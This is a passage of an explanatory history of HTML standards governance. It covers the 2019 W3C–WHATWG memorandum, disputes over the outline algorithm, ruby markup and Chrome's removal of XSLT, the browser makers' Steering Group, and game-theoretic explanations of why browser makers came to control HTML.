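W3C also agreed to mark HTML5, 5.1 and 5.2 as superseded once it endorsed a Review Draft, one of WHATWG's dated snapshots. Other W3C specifications that depend on HTML would cite the Living Standard.

W3C kept the power to endorse or decline Review Drafts, and it expected to take one to Recommendation at least once a year. It would set up a new HTML Working Group to pass its community's concerns to WHATWG and take drafts through W3C's approval stages. At each stage, WHATWG would add W3C's logo and the draft's new status to the same document, so there would be no separate W3C edition.

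W3C could still write extensions to HTML, and WHATWG agreed to help define the points where they would attach. Both sides could get advice from W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a panel that reviews the design of web technologies.

The two organisations share the copyright in drafts they publish jointly. Neither is supposed to turn the other's text into a rival specification without agreement. If one does, the other may end the memorandum, "criticize the action of publishing", or both. If W3C breaks this rule, it also loses its share of the copyright in later drafts, while WHATWG faces no equivalent loss.

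### Promised features and working features

WHATWG requires implementation commitments, which are statements from browser makers that they will build a feature. W3C requires implementation experience, which means somebody has already built the feature, before a specification can advance beyond Candidate Recommendation. A Review Draft can therefore contain features that meet WHATWG's requirement but not W3C's. Once both organisations were publishing the same document, W3C could no longer remove such features from its own copy.

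They solved this with margin notes that show which browsers support a feature. The information comes from outside sources such as caniuse, which tracks browser support, and wpt.fyi, which shows results from the browser makers' shared tests.

Suppose Google has built a new attribute into Chrome and Mozilla has only promised to add it to Firefox. WHATWG can put the attribute in the Living Standard and the next Review Draft. If W3C endorses that draft as a Candidate Recommendation, it treats the attribute as "at risk" because it has only one implementation. If it still has only one when the draft becomes a Recommendation, W3C treats the passage as "informative" (background information), while WHATWG still treats the same wording as a requirement.

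WHATWG refused to maintain these notes by hand or add detail to them for W3C's purposes, so the notes depend on what the outside sites track.

### An objection from start to finish

Suppose WHATWG adds an element for messages that disappear after a few seconds. W3C's accessibility group objects that a message may vanish before a screen reader has finished reading it. Under the memorandum, both sides have to make a good-faith effort at each stage before going on to the next:

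| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discussion | The accessibility group files an issue in WHATWG's public repository. The HTML Working Group explains the concern to the editors, and the editors' answer to the accessibility group | WHATWG's editors |
| 2. Escalation | The HTML Working Group takes the disagreement to the Steering Group | The four browser makers |
| 3. Alternatives | The HTML Working Group looks for another solution, such as an extension, or separate advice telling authors to keep messages on the screen | The HTML Working Group, for W3C's own documents |
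| 4. Advice | The TAG gives technical advice if either side, the objector or an affected W3C group asks for it | Nobody, as the advice is not binding |
| 5. Ruling | W3C's Director reads the record and accepts or rejects the objection | The Director, for W3C's endorsement only |
| 6. After an accepted objection | W3C can return to the Steering Group with new evidence, decline the draft, or endorse it together with a companion document | The Steering Group on the new appeal, W3C on the rest |
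| 7. Last resort | W3C's management and the Steering Group negotiate directly. If they fail, W3C may publish a Recommendation that differs from WHATWG's text, and WHATWG may end the memorandum | Each side for itself |

If the Director rejects the objection at stage 5, W3C endorses the draft. If he accepts it, the element still stays in the Living Standard unless WHATWG's editors or the Steering Group change their minds. Browser makers can ship the element without waiting for any of this.

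W3C's accessibility group started at the first stage in 2019, after reviewing a draft of HTML. In a message that November, *Re: HTML Accessibility Review*, the HTML Working Group advised it to file its concerns as issues in WHATWG's repository and offered to help file them.

### Surrender or partnership

Much of the press treated the memorandum as a defeat for W3C. ZDNet ran the headline *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*. *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (Tsai, 2019) quotes a more careful verdict from Laurie Voss, who wrote that W3C had officially acknowledged losing control of HTML "many years ago". A commenter on W3C's announcement complained that it had "kowtowed" to a group with little respect for it. W3C presented the agreement as a collaboration. It told its critics that it would keep an active and central role and would not endorse a specification its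 own community did not support.

The memorandum's text supports the press accounts of who writes HTML. W3C had to withdraw a long list of documents, while WHATWG had to withdraw none. WHATWG's editors and Steering Group decide what goes into the standard, and W3C's Director can only decide whether W3C endorses the result. WHATWG's Creative Commons licence already allowed anyone to publish a differing text, so W3C's right to do so was not a concession by WHATWG. The memorandum only added consequences if W3C used that right.

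But Voss was right that most of this had already happened. W3C gave up editions that browser makers mostly did not follow. In return it got joint copyright, its name on the drafts and an agreed route to the Steering Group. How much influence this gave W3C depended on how much WHATWG wanted its endorsement. WHATWG now had its own patent policy and could manage without that endorsement.

### The 2021 update

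The two organisations extended the arrangement on 30 June 2021, when W3C transferred six more specifications to WHATWG (W3C, 2021). The most important was Web IDL, the notation specification writers use to describe the functions that browsers offer to scripts. The other five included Preload and Resource Hints, which let page authors specify what the browser should fetch early. WHATWG would merge these five into HTML and the DOM, so that the definition of an element and its behaviour would be in one place.

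In 2019 W3C had mostly given up its copies of text that WHATWG already maintained, but this time it handed over specifications it had been developing itself. Many W3C groups rely on Web IDL, so the Web IDL editors promised to deal with the issues those groups raised.

The update also allowed but did not require W3C to endorse Web IDL and Fetch, WHATWG's standard for how browsers request files. W3C then added Fetch to the proposed charter of its HTML group, as Jia (2022) told members in *Proposed Charter for the HTML Working Group*.

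WHATWG made a small concession on membership by letting people who could not sign its participant agreement ask for an invitation. In *Update from the Steering Group*, Van Kesteren compared this to W3C's Invited Experts, but said WHATWG would use it only for "a select few cases".

### Endorsements and the outline algorithm

W3C began by endorsing drafts more or less as planned. In June 2020 it was asking for comments on WHATWG's DOM draft of June 2019 as a Proposed Recommendation, according to W3C's *Call for Review*. In 2021 W3C made the HTML draft of 29 January 2020 a Recommendation, and on 28 September it did the same for the DOM draft of 15 June 2020 (W3C, 2021). By then the DOM draft was fifteen months old and WHATWG had published a newer one.

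The next HTML draft, from January 2021, did not become a Recommendation, though W3C had planned to make it one that September. In 2022, Léonie Watson, a chair of the HTML Working Group, issued a call for consensus, *CFC: Publish HTML Review Draft as W3C CR*. She asked members to approve the draft as a Candidate Recommendation and said she would count silence as support.

Steve Faulkner objected because the draft still contained the outline algorithm, an unimplemented rule for setting heading levels by nesting. He also objected to its advice that authors could use `h1` for every heading. Several other accessibility specialists agreed with him. Patrick Lauke wanted the draft at least to include a clear warning about the lack of support. The margin notes were meant for such gaps, but they record browser features, and much of the problem here was bad advice to authors.

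The advice mattered because screen reader users rely on heading levels to navigate a page. The makers of the screen reader JAWS had tried to support the algorithm in 2011. They could not get it right and removed it, according to Faulkner, whom Roselli quotes in a later update to *There Is No Document Outline Algorithm* (2016).

Domenic Denicola, one of WHATWG's editors, objected to the same call for a different reason. W3C's privacy group had unresolved concerns about a feature for collecting reports from browsers, so Watson had proposed adding a warning to the Candidate Recommendation. WHATWG's editors had already rejected the warning. Watson argued that the memorandum allowed W3C to add "non-normative advice" (text that imposes no requirements). Denicola replied that W3C had no separate document to add it to, because the Review Draft was the Candidate Recommendation.

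Michael Champion, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, agreed with Denicola that the next step was to go to the Steering Group. He thought W3C could, as a last resort, publish a companion document as part of its Recommendation, but that this would be a step back toward the "Bad Old Days" of two standards. Watson closed the call with "no support and two objections".

Faulkner had first raised the outline algorithm with WHATWG in 2015. In April 2022, after the failed endorsement drew attention to it again, Faulkner (2022) wrote the change himself and submitted it to WHATWG. A BBC developer commented that the BBC had to warn its staff that this part of the standard did not describe what browsers did. Denicola would not simply delete the algorithm, because documents still have outlines, and asked for a replacement based on heading levels. Faulkner added one, using text from an earlier proposal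 by van Kesteren. Roselli reported that the old algorithm was gone by 1 July.

The accessibility specialists won this dispute without a formal ruling. Their argument was strong under WHATWG's own rules because no browser had implemented the algorithm in over a decade. They would have had a much harder time with the disappearing messages in the earlier example if browser makers had wanted to ship them.

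### W3C's HTML group stops endorsing drafts

Faulkner's employer had promised to withdraw its objection once WHATWG corrected the text, but W3C does not appear to have endorsed another HTML draft. In January 2025 somebody asked in the same discussion whether W3C planned to, and got no answer. The latest HTML draft that W3C fully approved therefore seems to be the one from January 2020, which still contains the outline algorithm.

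Reviewing a year's changes at once had also proved a poor use of people's time. The TAG received the June 2021 DOM draft that July and finished reviewing it in February 2023. In W3C's *Pre-CR review* (2021), it found the draft broadly acceptable but said such large reviews took a lot of resources and came too late "to make a meaningful difference". Browsers had already implemented most of the changes. The TAG asked to see individual features earlier, which in practice meant while WHATWG was still discussing them.

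W3C renewed the HTML group's charter for two years in June 2022. It then extended the charter to 6 December 2024 so that the group could reconsider its scope (Jia, 2024, *HTML Working Group charter extended until 06 December 2024*). No new charter followed, and in July 2026 the charter history on W3C's *HTML Working Group* page still listed the last one as "active but expired".

### The ruby dispute

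The power to write extensions has lasted longer. W3C has used it for ruby, the small characters that show how to pronounce a word in Japanese and other East Asian languages. HTML marks them up like this:

`<ruby>東<rt>とう</rt>京<rt>きょう</rt></ruby>`

W3C's model also lets an author write the whole word first and its pronunciation afterwards, using an element called `rb`:

`<ruby><rb>東</rb><rb>京</rb><rt>とう</rt><rt>きょう</rt></ruby>`

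A second new element, `rtc`, adds another line of annotation. W3C had included this model in its own HTML5, but WHATWG had never accepted it, so the memorandum left it without a maintained specification.

In *HTML Ruby PR Escalation to WHATWG SG*, the developer and specification writer known as fantasai took the matter to the Steering Group. She wrote that in 2018 WHATWG's editors had agreed to accept the model if a second implementer committed to it alongside Firefox. When W3C's side supplied the text in March 2020, the editors clarified that the second implementation had to be in WebKit or Blink and approved for release. Amazon's Kindle already supported `rb`, but WHATWG did not count it because it is not a web browser. She asked the Steering Group either to accept the text anyway or to let W3C publish an extension.

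The Steering Group chose the extension. W3C's *Agreement on HTML Ruby Markup* (2022) allowed W3C to copy some of WHATWG's text for the extension without breaking the memorandum, and to offer the extension to WHATWG once it met WHATWG's criteria. Progress was slow, partly because funding was intermittent. By December 2025 the HTML group had no valid charter, and the ruby specification needed "a new home", according to W3C's *WD Request for HTML Ruby Markup Extensions* (2025).

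W3C moved it to the Internationalization Working Group in March 2026 and published it as a Candidate Recommendation on 4 June. W3C's *Internationalization Working Group Charter* (2026) requires two independent implementations of every feature, but they need not be browsers. W3C expects part of the specification to qualify soon and the rest to wait for a second implementation. Kindle's support may therefore be enough for `rb` to become part of a W3C Recommendation, while WHATWG still waits for Apple or Google to implement it.

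## 2019 to 2026: how HTML has been governed under the browser makers

WHATWG did not count Kindle's support for `rb` because its rules depend on what browser makers will build. The rules are in a document called the Working Mode, which is older than the Steering Group. In it, WHATWG tells its editors not to "write fiction", meaning text that browsers do not follow. The outline algorithm was fiction in this sense. Van Kesteren wrote in *Working mode* that the biggest change since 2004 was requiring tests and implementer support for every change to a standard.

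### How a feature enters or leaves the standard

Suppose a developer wants HTML to have a new attribute. Under the Working Mode, this is what has to happen:

1. The developer describes the problem in an issue on WHATWG's public tracker. A rough idea can first mature elsewhere, for example in a W3C group or in the developer's own repository.
2. At least two implementers say they support the attribute. WHATWG wants to hear that they would like to build it soon, and not just that it seems reasonable, but their support does not commit them to anything.
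3. Somebody writes tests, which should cover errors and extreme values as well as normal use.
4. The developer files a bug report with every engine that fails the tests, so that its makers know what they need to change.
5. At least one other person reviews the text. For a major change, WHATWG recommends allowing a week or more. The editor then merges it into the Living Standard.
6. A participant who thinks the editor has misjudged the implementers' support can appeal to the Steering Group.

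Editors can correct wording and obvious slips without meeting these requirements. For a new feature, the Working Mode only recommends that no implementer strongly object. But under WHATWG's checklist for changes to HTML, a change should have two interested implementers "and none opposed", which comes close to giving each implementer a veto.

Editors do enforce the smaller requirements. On 21 November 2025, van Kesteren (2025) pointed out that a change to the DOM standard was missing only its bug reports. Within twelve hours, Chen (2025) had added them and called the change ready to merge. Appeals are a last resort. Wilson wrote that it would be "somewhat catastrophic" for the Steering Group to override or remove an editor, and that in practice people work by consensus.

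Large features can also go through a series of stages, from 0 (a description of the problem) to 4 (part of the standard). According to WHATWG's description of the process, a proposal needs the support of two implementers to advance, and only editors and representatives of browser engines should record that it has advanced. By April 2025, after more than a year of this process, one proposal had reached stage 4, one was at stage 3 and six were at stages 1 and 2 (WHATWG, 2025). Many other changes went straight to an editor.

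A WHATWG editor can remove a feature from the standard only if few browsers support it or browser makers are already removing it, and somebody has to add a test that it is gone. WHATWG explains in its FAQ that removals are rare because implementers hesitate to break pages, and that a removal requires extensive data on how many pages would change.

### The proposal to remove XSLT

XSLT (Extensible Stylesheet Language Transformations) is a W3C language from 1999 for turning one XML document into another, or into HTML. An XML file can name an XSLT stylesheet near the top:

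`<?xml-stylesheet type="text/xsl" href="timetable.xsl"?>`

Suppose the file contains this train:

`<train><from>Leeds</from><departs>09:15</departs></train>`

The stylesheet contains a template that says what to do with a train:

`<xsl:template match="train"><p><xsl:value-of select="from"/>, <xsl:value-of select="departs"/></p></xsl:template>`

The browser builds `<p>Leeds, 09:15</p>` from the two and displays it, while other programs can still read the original XML. Bloggers use XSLT to make their news feeds readable, and site owners use it for sitemaps, which are lists of pages for search engines. Scripts can also run transformations through the `XSLTProcessor` interface.

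On 1 August 2025 Mason Freed of Google asked in WHATWG's HTML repository whether browsers should drop XSLT. Many people assumed Google had already decided. Meyer (2025) replied in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* that somebody from Mozilla had first raised the idea at one of WHATWG's regular meetings. Members of the Mozilla and WebKit teams had then given it mostly tentative support, he said. He added that the process was opaque to most outsiders and could take years. Brian Kardell said on a podcast by Igalia, a company that works on browser engines, that people had not understood that the proposal was only at stage 1.

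According to Meyer, the discussion still began to turn into personal attacks, and WHATWG locked the thread. Freed (2025) quotes a critic who thought that locking threads was childish, and that people who had to do it to avoid opposition were probably in the wrong.

#### Security and usage

Freed's main argument was security. Chrome ran XSLT with libxslt, an old and complex library written in C. A malicious page can sometimes make such code write outside its allotted memory and then run the attacker's instructions. Freed (2025) wrote in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, his formal notice to Chrome's developers on 24 October, that nobody had maintained libxslt for about six months of that year and that attackers had recently exploited XSLT. Every Chrome user faced this risk, including the great majority who never opened a page that needed XSLT.

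By his figures, scripts used `XSLTProcessor` on about 0.05 per cent of page loads, fifty times the 0.001 per cent below which Chrome normally considers a removal safe. Stylesheets named in XML files accounted for about 0.001 per cent. Chrome for Developers' *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* gives a lower figure, about 0.02 per cent for all uses combined, which fits with Freed's remark that the numbers fluctuate.

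Freed also checked how removing XSLT would affect the sites that used it. About three quarters showed no visible damage, often because they could fall back on a JavaScript library. He had written a polyfill, a script that supplies a feature the browser lacks, and adding it repaired 82 per cent of the rest. By these figures, between 4 and 5 per cent of the sites using XSLT would stay broken even if their owners added the polyfill. The actual proportion would be higher, because some owners would not add it. One of Meyer's readers doubted that anyone would report a bug in a page written twenty years ago.

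Page loads are also a poor measure of how many sites use a feature. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026), an article labelled as AI-written, describes a check of 50 well-known New Zealand sites. Nine of the 36 readable sitemaps used XSLT. People rarely open a sitemap in a browser, so a quarter of these sites could use XSLT in their sitemaps and hardly affect Chrome's figures. Losing XSLT does little harm to sitemaps, since search engines read the XML directly.

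#### The objections

Some companies and individual site owners had a lot to lose from the removal of XSLT from browsers. In *Removing XSLT from the browser*, published on the blog of the XSLT software company Saxonica, Tovey-Walsh (2025) wrote that the change would break thousands of the company's pages and perhaps tens of thousands of others. He also thought browsers were moving towards a monoculture. In *Wer sieht schon gerne XML?*, the blogger Pfefferle (2026) wrote that he had just finished styling all the XML he could find in his WordPress site. He liked XSLT because it needed neither JavaScript nor extra software on the server.

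In *Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture*, a company described internal tools that had been stable for over a decade, and routers that relied on the same XML and could not be updated. A survey of public websites would have been unlikely to find either. myx (2026) submitted the same request to WebKit in March, and WebKit's developers closed it as invalid.

Other critics accepted that the old code was dangerous but wanted browser makers to replace it. *What is the issue with the HTML Standard?* reproduces one counter-proposal, which was to adopt XSLT 3.0. On Chrome's mailing list, people asked why Chrome could not include the polyfill, so that old pages would keep working without their owners' help. Chris Harrelson, a reviewer of Freed's notice, answered that building it in and maintaining it was "much harder than it might seem". Another participant asked whether XSLT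 could return if somebody rewrote the code in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent this kind of memory error. Freed said this was not the plan.

Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 153 beta* describes how Google rewrote some of its other XML code in Rust, so safer XML code was feasible, at least for features that Google wanted to keep. Meyer's defence was that the Chrome team had a fixed budget, however rich Google was. That fairly describes the team's choice, but it also means that whether other people's pages would keep working depended partly on one company's budget.

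#### The decision and what followed

By the time of Freed's notice, WHATWG had moved the proposal to stage 3. He recorded Gecko's and WebKit's positions as "Positive" and web developers' as "Negative". Chrome's reviewers approved the plan on 29 October, five days after he sent it and less than three months after he first asked the question. They asked him to switch XSLT off earlier in test versions to find damage he had missed. Meyer was right about where the idea came from, but Google went ahead, as others had expected.

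WHATWG's text changed much less. In August 2025 Freed opened a request to delete XSLT from the DOM standard, with the lines for interested implementers still blank. A year later the XSLT section was still there, and the editors added a warning against using XSLT. In the discussion of the warning's wording, Freed (2026) argued that browsers were decades behind, because they had only implemented version 1.0 while W3C had published version 3.0 in 2017. He thanked the editors for merging the warning on 25 August 2026 (Freed). One of Meyer's readers called it "bad stewardship" that browser makers had chosen not to update XSLT.

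On 17 November 2026 Google released Chrome 158 with XSLT switched off. Individual sites can apply to keep it, and companies can turn it back on for the computers they manage, but both exceptions end on 17 August 2027. Microsoft planned to do the same in Edge 159 in December, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026). Apple and Mozilla had said they would remove XSLT too.

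Site owners who open an affected file in Chrome now see raw XML. Dan Taylor (2026), in *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn’t Broken*, advised them against unnecessary repairs, since search engines could still read the file. WordPress, the most popular system for managing websites, had attached XSLT stylesheets to its sitemaps since version 5.5. Its developers dropped them from version 7.2, scheduled for 8 December. XSLT still works on servers, and W3C's standard for it remains in place. In April 2026, Kardell and other members of a W3C mailing list were still looking for an uncontroversial way to explain where XSLT now belonged.

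### Four seats and three engines

Edge loses XSLT almost as soon as Chrome does because both use the same engine. When Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla formed the Steering Group in December 2017, WHATWG counted Blink, Edge, Gecko and WebKit as the four major engines. Microsoft moved Edge to Chromium in January 2020, which left three, but it kept its seat in the group. In March 2026 WHATWG listed the group's representatives as Anne van Kesteren (Apple), Chris Wilson (Google), Diego González (Microsoft) and Tantek Çelik (Mozilla).

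The Working Mode does not define "implementer", so Google and Microsoft could in theory count as two implementers supporting a feature, even though their browsers share an engine. WHATWG seems to count engines instead. Its checklist for HTML has lines for bugs in Chromium, Gecko and WebKit, but none for Edge. In the ruby dispute, the editors also specified which engines would satisfy them.

On this reading, Microsoft's move made the rule harder for Google to meet. Google used to have three possible partners with their own engines, but now it has to persuade Apple or Mozilla. Apple and Mozilla can still add a feature together if Google does not oppose it. When the three engines behave differently and neither discussion nor existing pages settle the matter, the Working Mode suggests aligning with the majority. Any two engines are now a majority, so Apple and Mozilla also have an advantage in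 these cases.

The web lost an independent test of its specifications, though. When Microsoft's engineers wrote their own engine from WHATWG's text, they sometimes read a passage differently from Google's engineers, which meant the passage was probably unclear. Now that the two companies' browsers share an engine, a mistake in Chromium can appear in both, so their agreement doesn't show whether the text is clear.

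A Steering Group decision needs three of the four companies, so Google and Microsoft together can block an appeal but cannot win one, and the same is true of Apple and Mozilla. Microsoft uses Google's engine but is free to vote against Google, and the two may disagree about privacy or advertising. But the group decides appeals in its members' "capacity as implementers", and Google and Microsoft now implement most features with the same code.

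Two newer projects could add independent engines: Ladybird, which a non-profit is developing from scratch, and Servo, which began as a research project at Mozilla. Neither is listed on WHATWG's checklist, although Deno and Node.js, which run JavaScript outside browsers, are listed for the few features they share with browsers. Neither has a seat in the Steering Group, which requires an engine with significant market share. Their developers can propose changes like anyone else, and WHATWG offers to prioritize implementers' questions and to answer them in confidence on request. The detailed standard helps these developers most, because in 2004 the makers of a new engine would have had to work out most error handling by studying Internet Explorer.

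### How the shared tests measure compatibility

WHATWG and W3C keep their tests in one public collection, web-platform-tests, as WHATWG's *Testsuite* explains. Each test is usually a small page that performs an operation and compares the result with what the standard requires. A test of the misnested tags described earlier could put `<b>1<i>2</b>3</i>` into an element called `box` and then make this check:

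`assert_equals(box.innerHTML, "<b>1<i>2</i></b><i>3</i>")`

An engine fails if it builds a different tree. Browser makers run the same files on every engine, so a failure shows a mistake in that engine, the standard or the test. Engineers can also write tests before anyone edits the standard, to find out what browsers currently do. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) describes WebKit's developers contributing tests for a new `script` attribute before the editors had merged its text into the standard.

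The collection covers far more than anyone could fix in a year, so in the yearly Interop project, browser makers and a few other companies choose a limited number of areas to work on, such as a layout feature or a kind of form control. The project scores each browser on how many of the chosen tests it passes, and calculates a combined score from the tests that every browser passes. Suppose an area has 100 tests, and three browsers fail two, four and five of them. If they all fail different tests, the combined score is only 89, although no browser scores below 95. The combined score is more useful to web authors, who need a feature to work in every browser.

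The scores of 89 and 95 per cent cover only the areas that the participants choose, which leave out features they do not intend to build, so they do not show how much of the whole web platform works alike. The tests also measure only whether the engines agree, not whether a feature is supported. Freed noted that the existing XSLT tests would have to be changed or removed. If all three engines drop XSLT and the tests require its absence, the engines will be perfectly compatible even though Pfefferle's feed will still be unreadable.

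### Who takes part

The browser makers also send many people to W3C, where most of the web's other standards are written. Besides counting representatives, Xavier and colleagues studied which subjects interested each organisation in July 2024. They used a statistical method that normally finds topics in texts by looking for words that occur together, but treated each organisation as a text and the groups it sent people to as its words. The method sorted W3C's 38 largest groups into five topics.

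Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla concentrated on the topic that combined core web technologies with privacy and advertising. Groups working on accessibility formed a separate topic, although Xavier and colleagues had thought these groups might be spread across several, since accessibility matters for every technology. The separation is consistent with Steve Faulkner's complaint in 2018 that nobody among WHATWG's editors spoke for people with disabilities, though his complaint was about a different organisation from the one studied.

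Large companies supplied 69 per cent of W3C members' representatives, and organisations based in the United States supplied 66 per cent. Xavier and colleagues still thought smaller organisations could have an impact in groups that interested the browser makers less, because most organisations put more than half their people into a single topic. HTML is among the technologies that interest browser makers most, so this opportunity largely doesn't extend to it.

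The figures show who joined a group, not who wrote its specifications or chaired its meetings. The researchers also used a language model to classify companies, and it was right for 87 per cent of the 60 organisations they checked by hand. The figures don't cover WHATWG, which has no membership to count.

Counting WHATWG's editors by employer from its official list would be misleading. WHATWG warns that the editor named there is mainly a liaison with the Steering Group and may have delegated the editing. It recommends checking each standard's acknowledgments to see who does the daily work. Even an accurate count of contributors would miss the main inequality, which is that an outsider can write a whole feature but still needs two browser makers to support it.

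### Whether this serves users

Users benefit when a page works in any browser, and the Working Mode is well suited to this. Editors no longer add features that only one company wants, and each change comes with tests and bug reports. Outsiders can follow the discussions and contribute without paying a fee, as Faulkner did when he replaced the outline algorithm. Losing XSLT was probably good for most people too, since they never used it and their browsers became harder to attack.

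But the rules don't list users' interests as a separate consideration. The Working Mode gives four considerations for resolving a problem with a standard: what implementations do, what the ideal behaviour is, which solution would require the fewest implementations to change, and what implementers want to do. Users and web authors are considered only as part of "ideal behaviour", if at all. W3C's design principles for HTML5, by contrast, put users first.

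This matters most when the browser makers agree with one another. If they disagree, each has a reason to look for evidence that a change would hurt people, and an outsider may find an ally. The developers of all three engines wanted to remove XSLT. An appeal would have been almost hopeless, because the usual ground for one is that a change lacks support from several implementers. The opponents of Apple's position on `longdesc` at least got a written ruling from an organisation that did not make browsers. In the XSLT case, Freed answered many of his critics in public, but he had also proposed the removal.

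An independent body might have insisted on a longer transition, or on a polyfill built into the browser for pages nobody maintains. But it could not have made Google keep libxslt, just as W3C could not make Apple support `longdesc`.

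## Why the browser makers prevailed: the explanations tested against other standards

In 2004, WHATWG's founders had only about a tenth of the browser market between them, and Microsoft, which had most of the rest, stayed out. The browser makers' power to refuse therefore can't explain the whole history, because any explanation must also account for how such a small group succeeded.

### Four explanations

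| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Browser makers could refuse to implement a specification | A specification fails if the makers of widely used browsers reject it, whatever a formal standards body decides |
| Their design kept existing pages working | Features spread even if only small browser makers support them at first, and designs that break pages fail even with formal approval |
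| They supplied an open forum and a full-time editor | When two groups offer similar designs, browser makers follow the text that is more detailed and more up to date |
| W3C misjudged its public | W3C's formats do well among its members' customers and badly on the public web, and W3C recovers once it corrects the mistake |

Browser makers can stop a specification by refusing to build it, but their refusal does not determine what replaces it. This power explains the events of 2018 well, when four browser makers stopped DOM 4.1 this way, but it explains those of 2004 poorly. WHATWG's founders could keep XForms out of a tenth of the market at most. Microsoft's refusal hurt XHTML most, but Microsoft had not agreed to build WHATWG's features either. If refusal had settled the matter, WHATWG's HTML should have failed too.

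Compatibility explains the events of 2004 much better, because authors could use the founders' features without waiting for Microsoft. XHTML's history supports this, since authors mostly adopted it in the one style that older browsers could read as HTML. But compatibility explains only why HTML beat XHTML 2. From 2007, W3C and WHATWG were publishing nearly the same text, so neither had a compatibility advantage.

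WHATWG's detailed text, which an editor corrected every day, helps to explain why the browser makers prevailed. Openness made less difference, since W3C's new HTML group was also open to anyone. After the San Jose workshop, Hickson had complained in a post that W3C quotes that there had "simply never been a Web specification written in enough detail". The History of the Web describes a feedback loop in which browser makers built features from WHATWG's drafts, and the bugs they found led to changes in the text. This process required one editor's salary, which Opera and later Google paid, but not a large market share. Google did not release a browser until September 2008.

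W3C's misjudgement explains why there was a gap for the browser makers to fill. Hickson wrote in 2004 that W3C's members were "solving problems that every day Web users don't see". XForms did find users in places such as British local government, as we would expect from this explanation. But W3C corrected its mistake in 2006 and 2007 and still gave up its own HTML in 2019.

So the explanations apply to different periods. W3C left the work undone, and a compatible design let a small group do it. Browser makers then kept using the text Hickson maintained. Refusal became decisive only once all the major browser makers were on the same side. Compatibility seems the most important of the four, because without it the founders would probably never have got past their tenth of the market.

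### A coordination game

A small game shows why compatibility mattered so much, and what a formal standards body can add. All the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a site author gains one point for each 1% of users whose browser supports a new feature. The author loses 30 points by writing the feature into a site, and another 10 by adding a script for browsers that lack it.

| What the author does | Users reached | Gain | Cost | Result |
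|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a feature that only the founders' browsers support | 10% | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Uses the same feature with a script for Internet Explorer | 100% | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| Uses a feature that every browser supports | 100% | 100 | 30 | +70 |

Without the script, the author waits for Microsoft. With it, Microsoft's support is worth only another 10 points, so the author can go ahead.

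Now suppose that two browser makers, A and B, each have to choose between keeping the present format and switching to a new one. In each cell, A's result comes first:

| | B keeps the old format | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old format | 0, 0 | 1, −5 |
| A switches | −5, 1 | 4, 4 |

A maker that switches alone loses 5 points, because old pages break in its browser and users leave, some of them for the other maker's browser. If both switch, authors start writing for the new format and each maker gains 4 points. Neither maker wants to change its choice alone, whether both have kept the old format or both have switched, so they can get stuck with the old format even though both would prefer the new one.

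If A thinks B will switch with probability *p*, switching is worth 4*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 9*p* − 5, to A on average, and keeping the old format is worth *p*. A should therefore switch only if *p* is above 5/8, or 62.5 per cent.

Suppose A first puts the chance at 50 per cent. Switching is then worth −0.5 and keeping 0.5, so A waits. If a formal body endorses the new format and A now puts the chance at 80 per cent, switching is worth 2.2 and keeping 0.8. B reasons likewise, and both switch, although neither has to obey the endorsement. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) suggests that real endorsements can work like this. Standards bodies usually cannot enforce anything, but their approval may signal what their members intend to do.

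In a real example from early 1997, two groups of manufacturers launched incompatible modems that could receive data at 56 kilobits per second. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) reports that none of the largest internet providers had adopted either type by October. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, announced a compromise in February 1998 and approved it in September, and sales were strong afterwards. Both groups had expected to adopt the union's standard eventually.

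An endorsement can fail in two ways. First, it may not change what browser makers expect each other to do. For example, when Google said that Chrome would not implement DOM 4.1, W3C's approval could hardly have persuaded Mozilla that Google would. Second, the new format may be a bad choice for a browser maker even if its competitor switches too. Suppose the format breaks so many old pages that users leave both browsers for a third one, and each maker loses 2 points instead of gaining 4. Each maker is then better off keeping the old format, whatever it expects the other to do. XML's strict error handling put browser makers in roughly this position.

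A formal body then has to change the results themselves. It can redesign the format to break fewer pages or, as W3C did, obtain patent promises that make the format safer to implement.

In *JavaScript*, a history of the language, Wirfs-Brock and Eich (2020) write that "browser game theory" generally keeps browser makers from competing on language features but not on speed. A faster engine helps its users immediately, even if no other browser changes.

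### What the economic models add

In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) ask whether talking or acting is the better way to agree on a standard. In their model, two firms choose between two incompatible technologies. Both would rather agree than not, but each prefers a different technology. In a committee, they negotiate before making any irreversible choice, and each may hold out in the hope that the other gives in. In a market, without negotiating, they agree only if one commits first and the other follows. If both commit at once, they may end up with different technologies.

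The committee is slower but more likely to produce agreement, and in the model it does better overall even after accounting for the delay. A mixture, in which firms negotiate but can commit on their own at any time, does better still. WHATWG was close to this mixture, since it discussed drafts in public while browser makers shipped features from them. In 2004, W3C's members proposed something closer to a pure committee, which would begin with requirements and use cases.

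In the model, both firms can put a decision into effect. The model therefore leaves out what was most unusual about San Jose, where most of the people who voted against extending HTML did not make browsers. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) also points out that the committee in this model is only a place to negotiate. It has no rules about membership, voting or patents, so the model cannot be used to compare W3C's rules with WHATWG's.

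Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, study how the sponsor of a technology chooses a body to approve it. In Chiao and colleagues' account of the model, users value the technology at *a* + *b* + *c*. Everyone knows *a*, the strength of the proposal. The quality *b* is unknown until the standards body examines the proposal, and *c* is what the sponsor concedes to users, such as cheaper patent licences. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit. The sponsor picks a concession and one of many bodies, some of which favour sponsors more and others users. The body decides whether to endorse the technology, and users adopt it if they expect its value to be at least zero.

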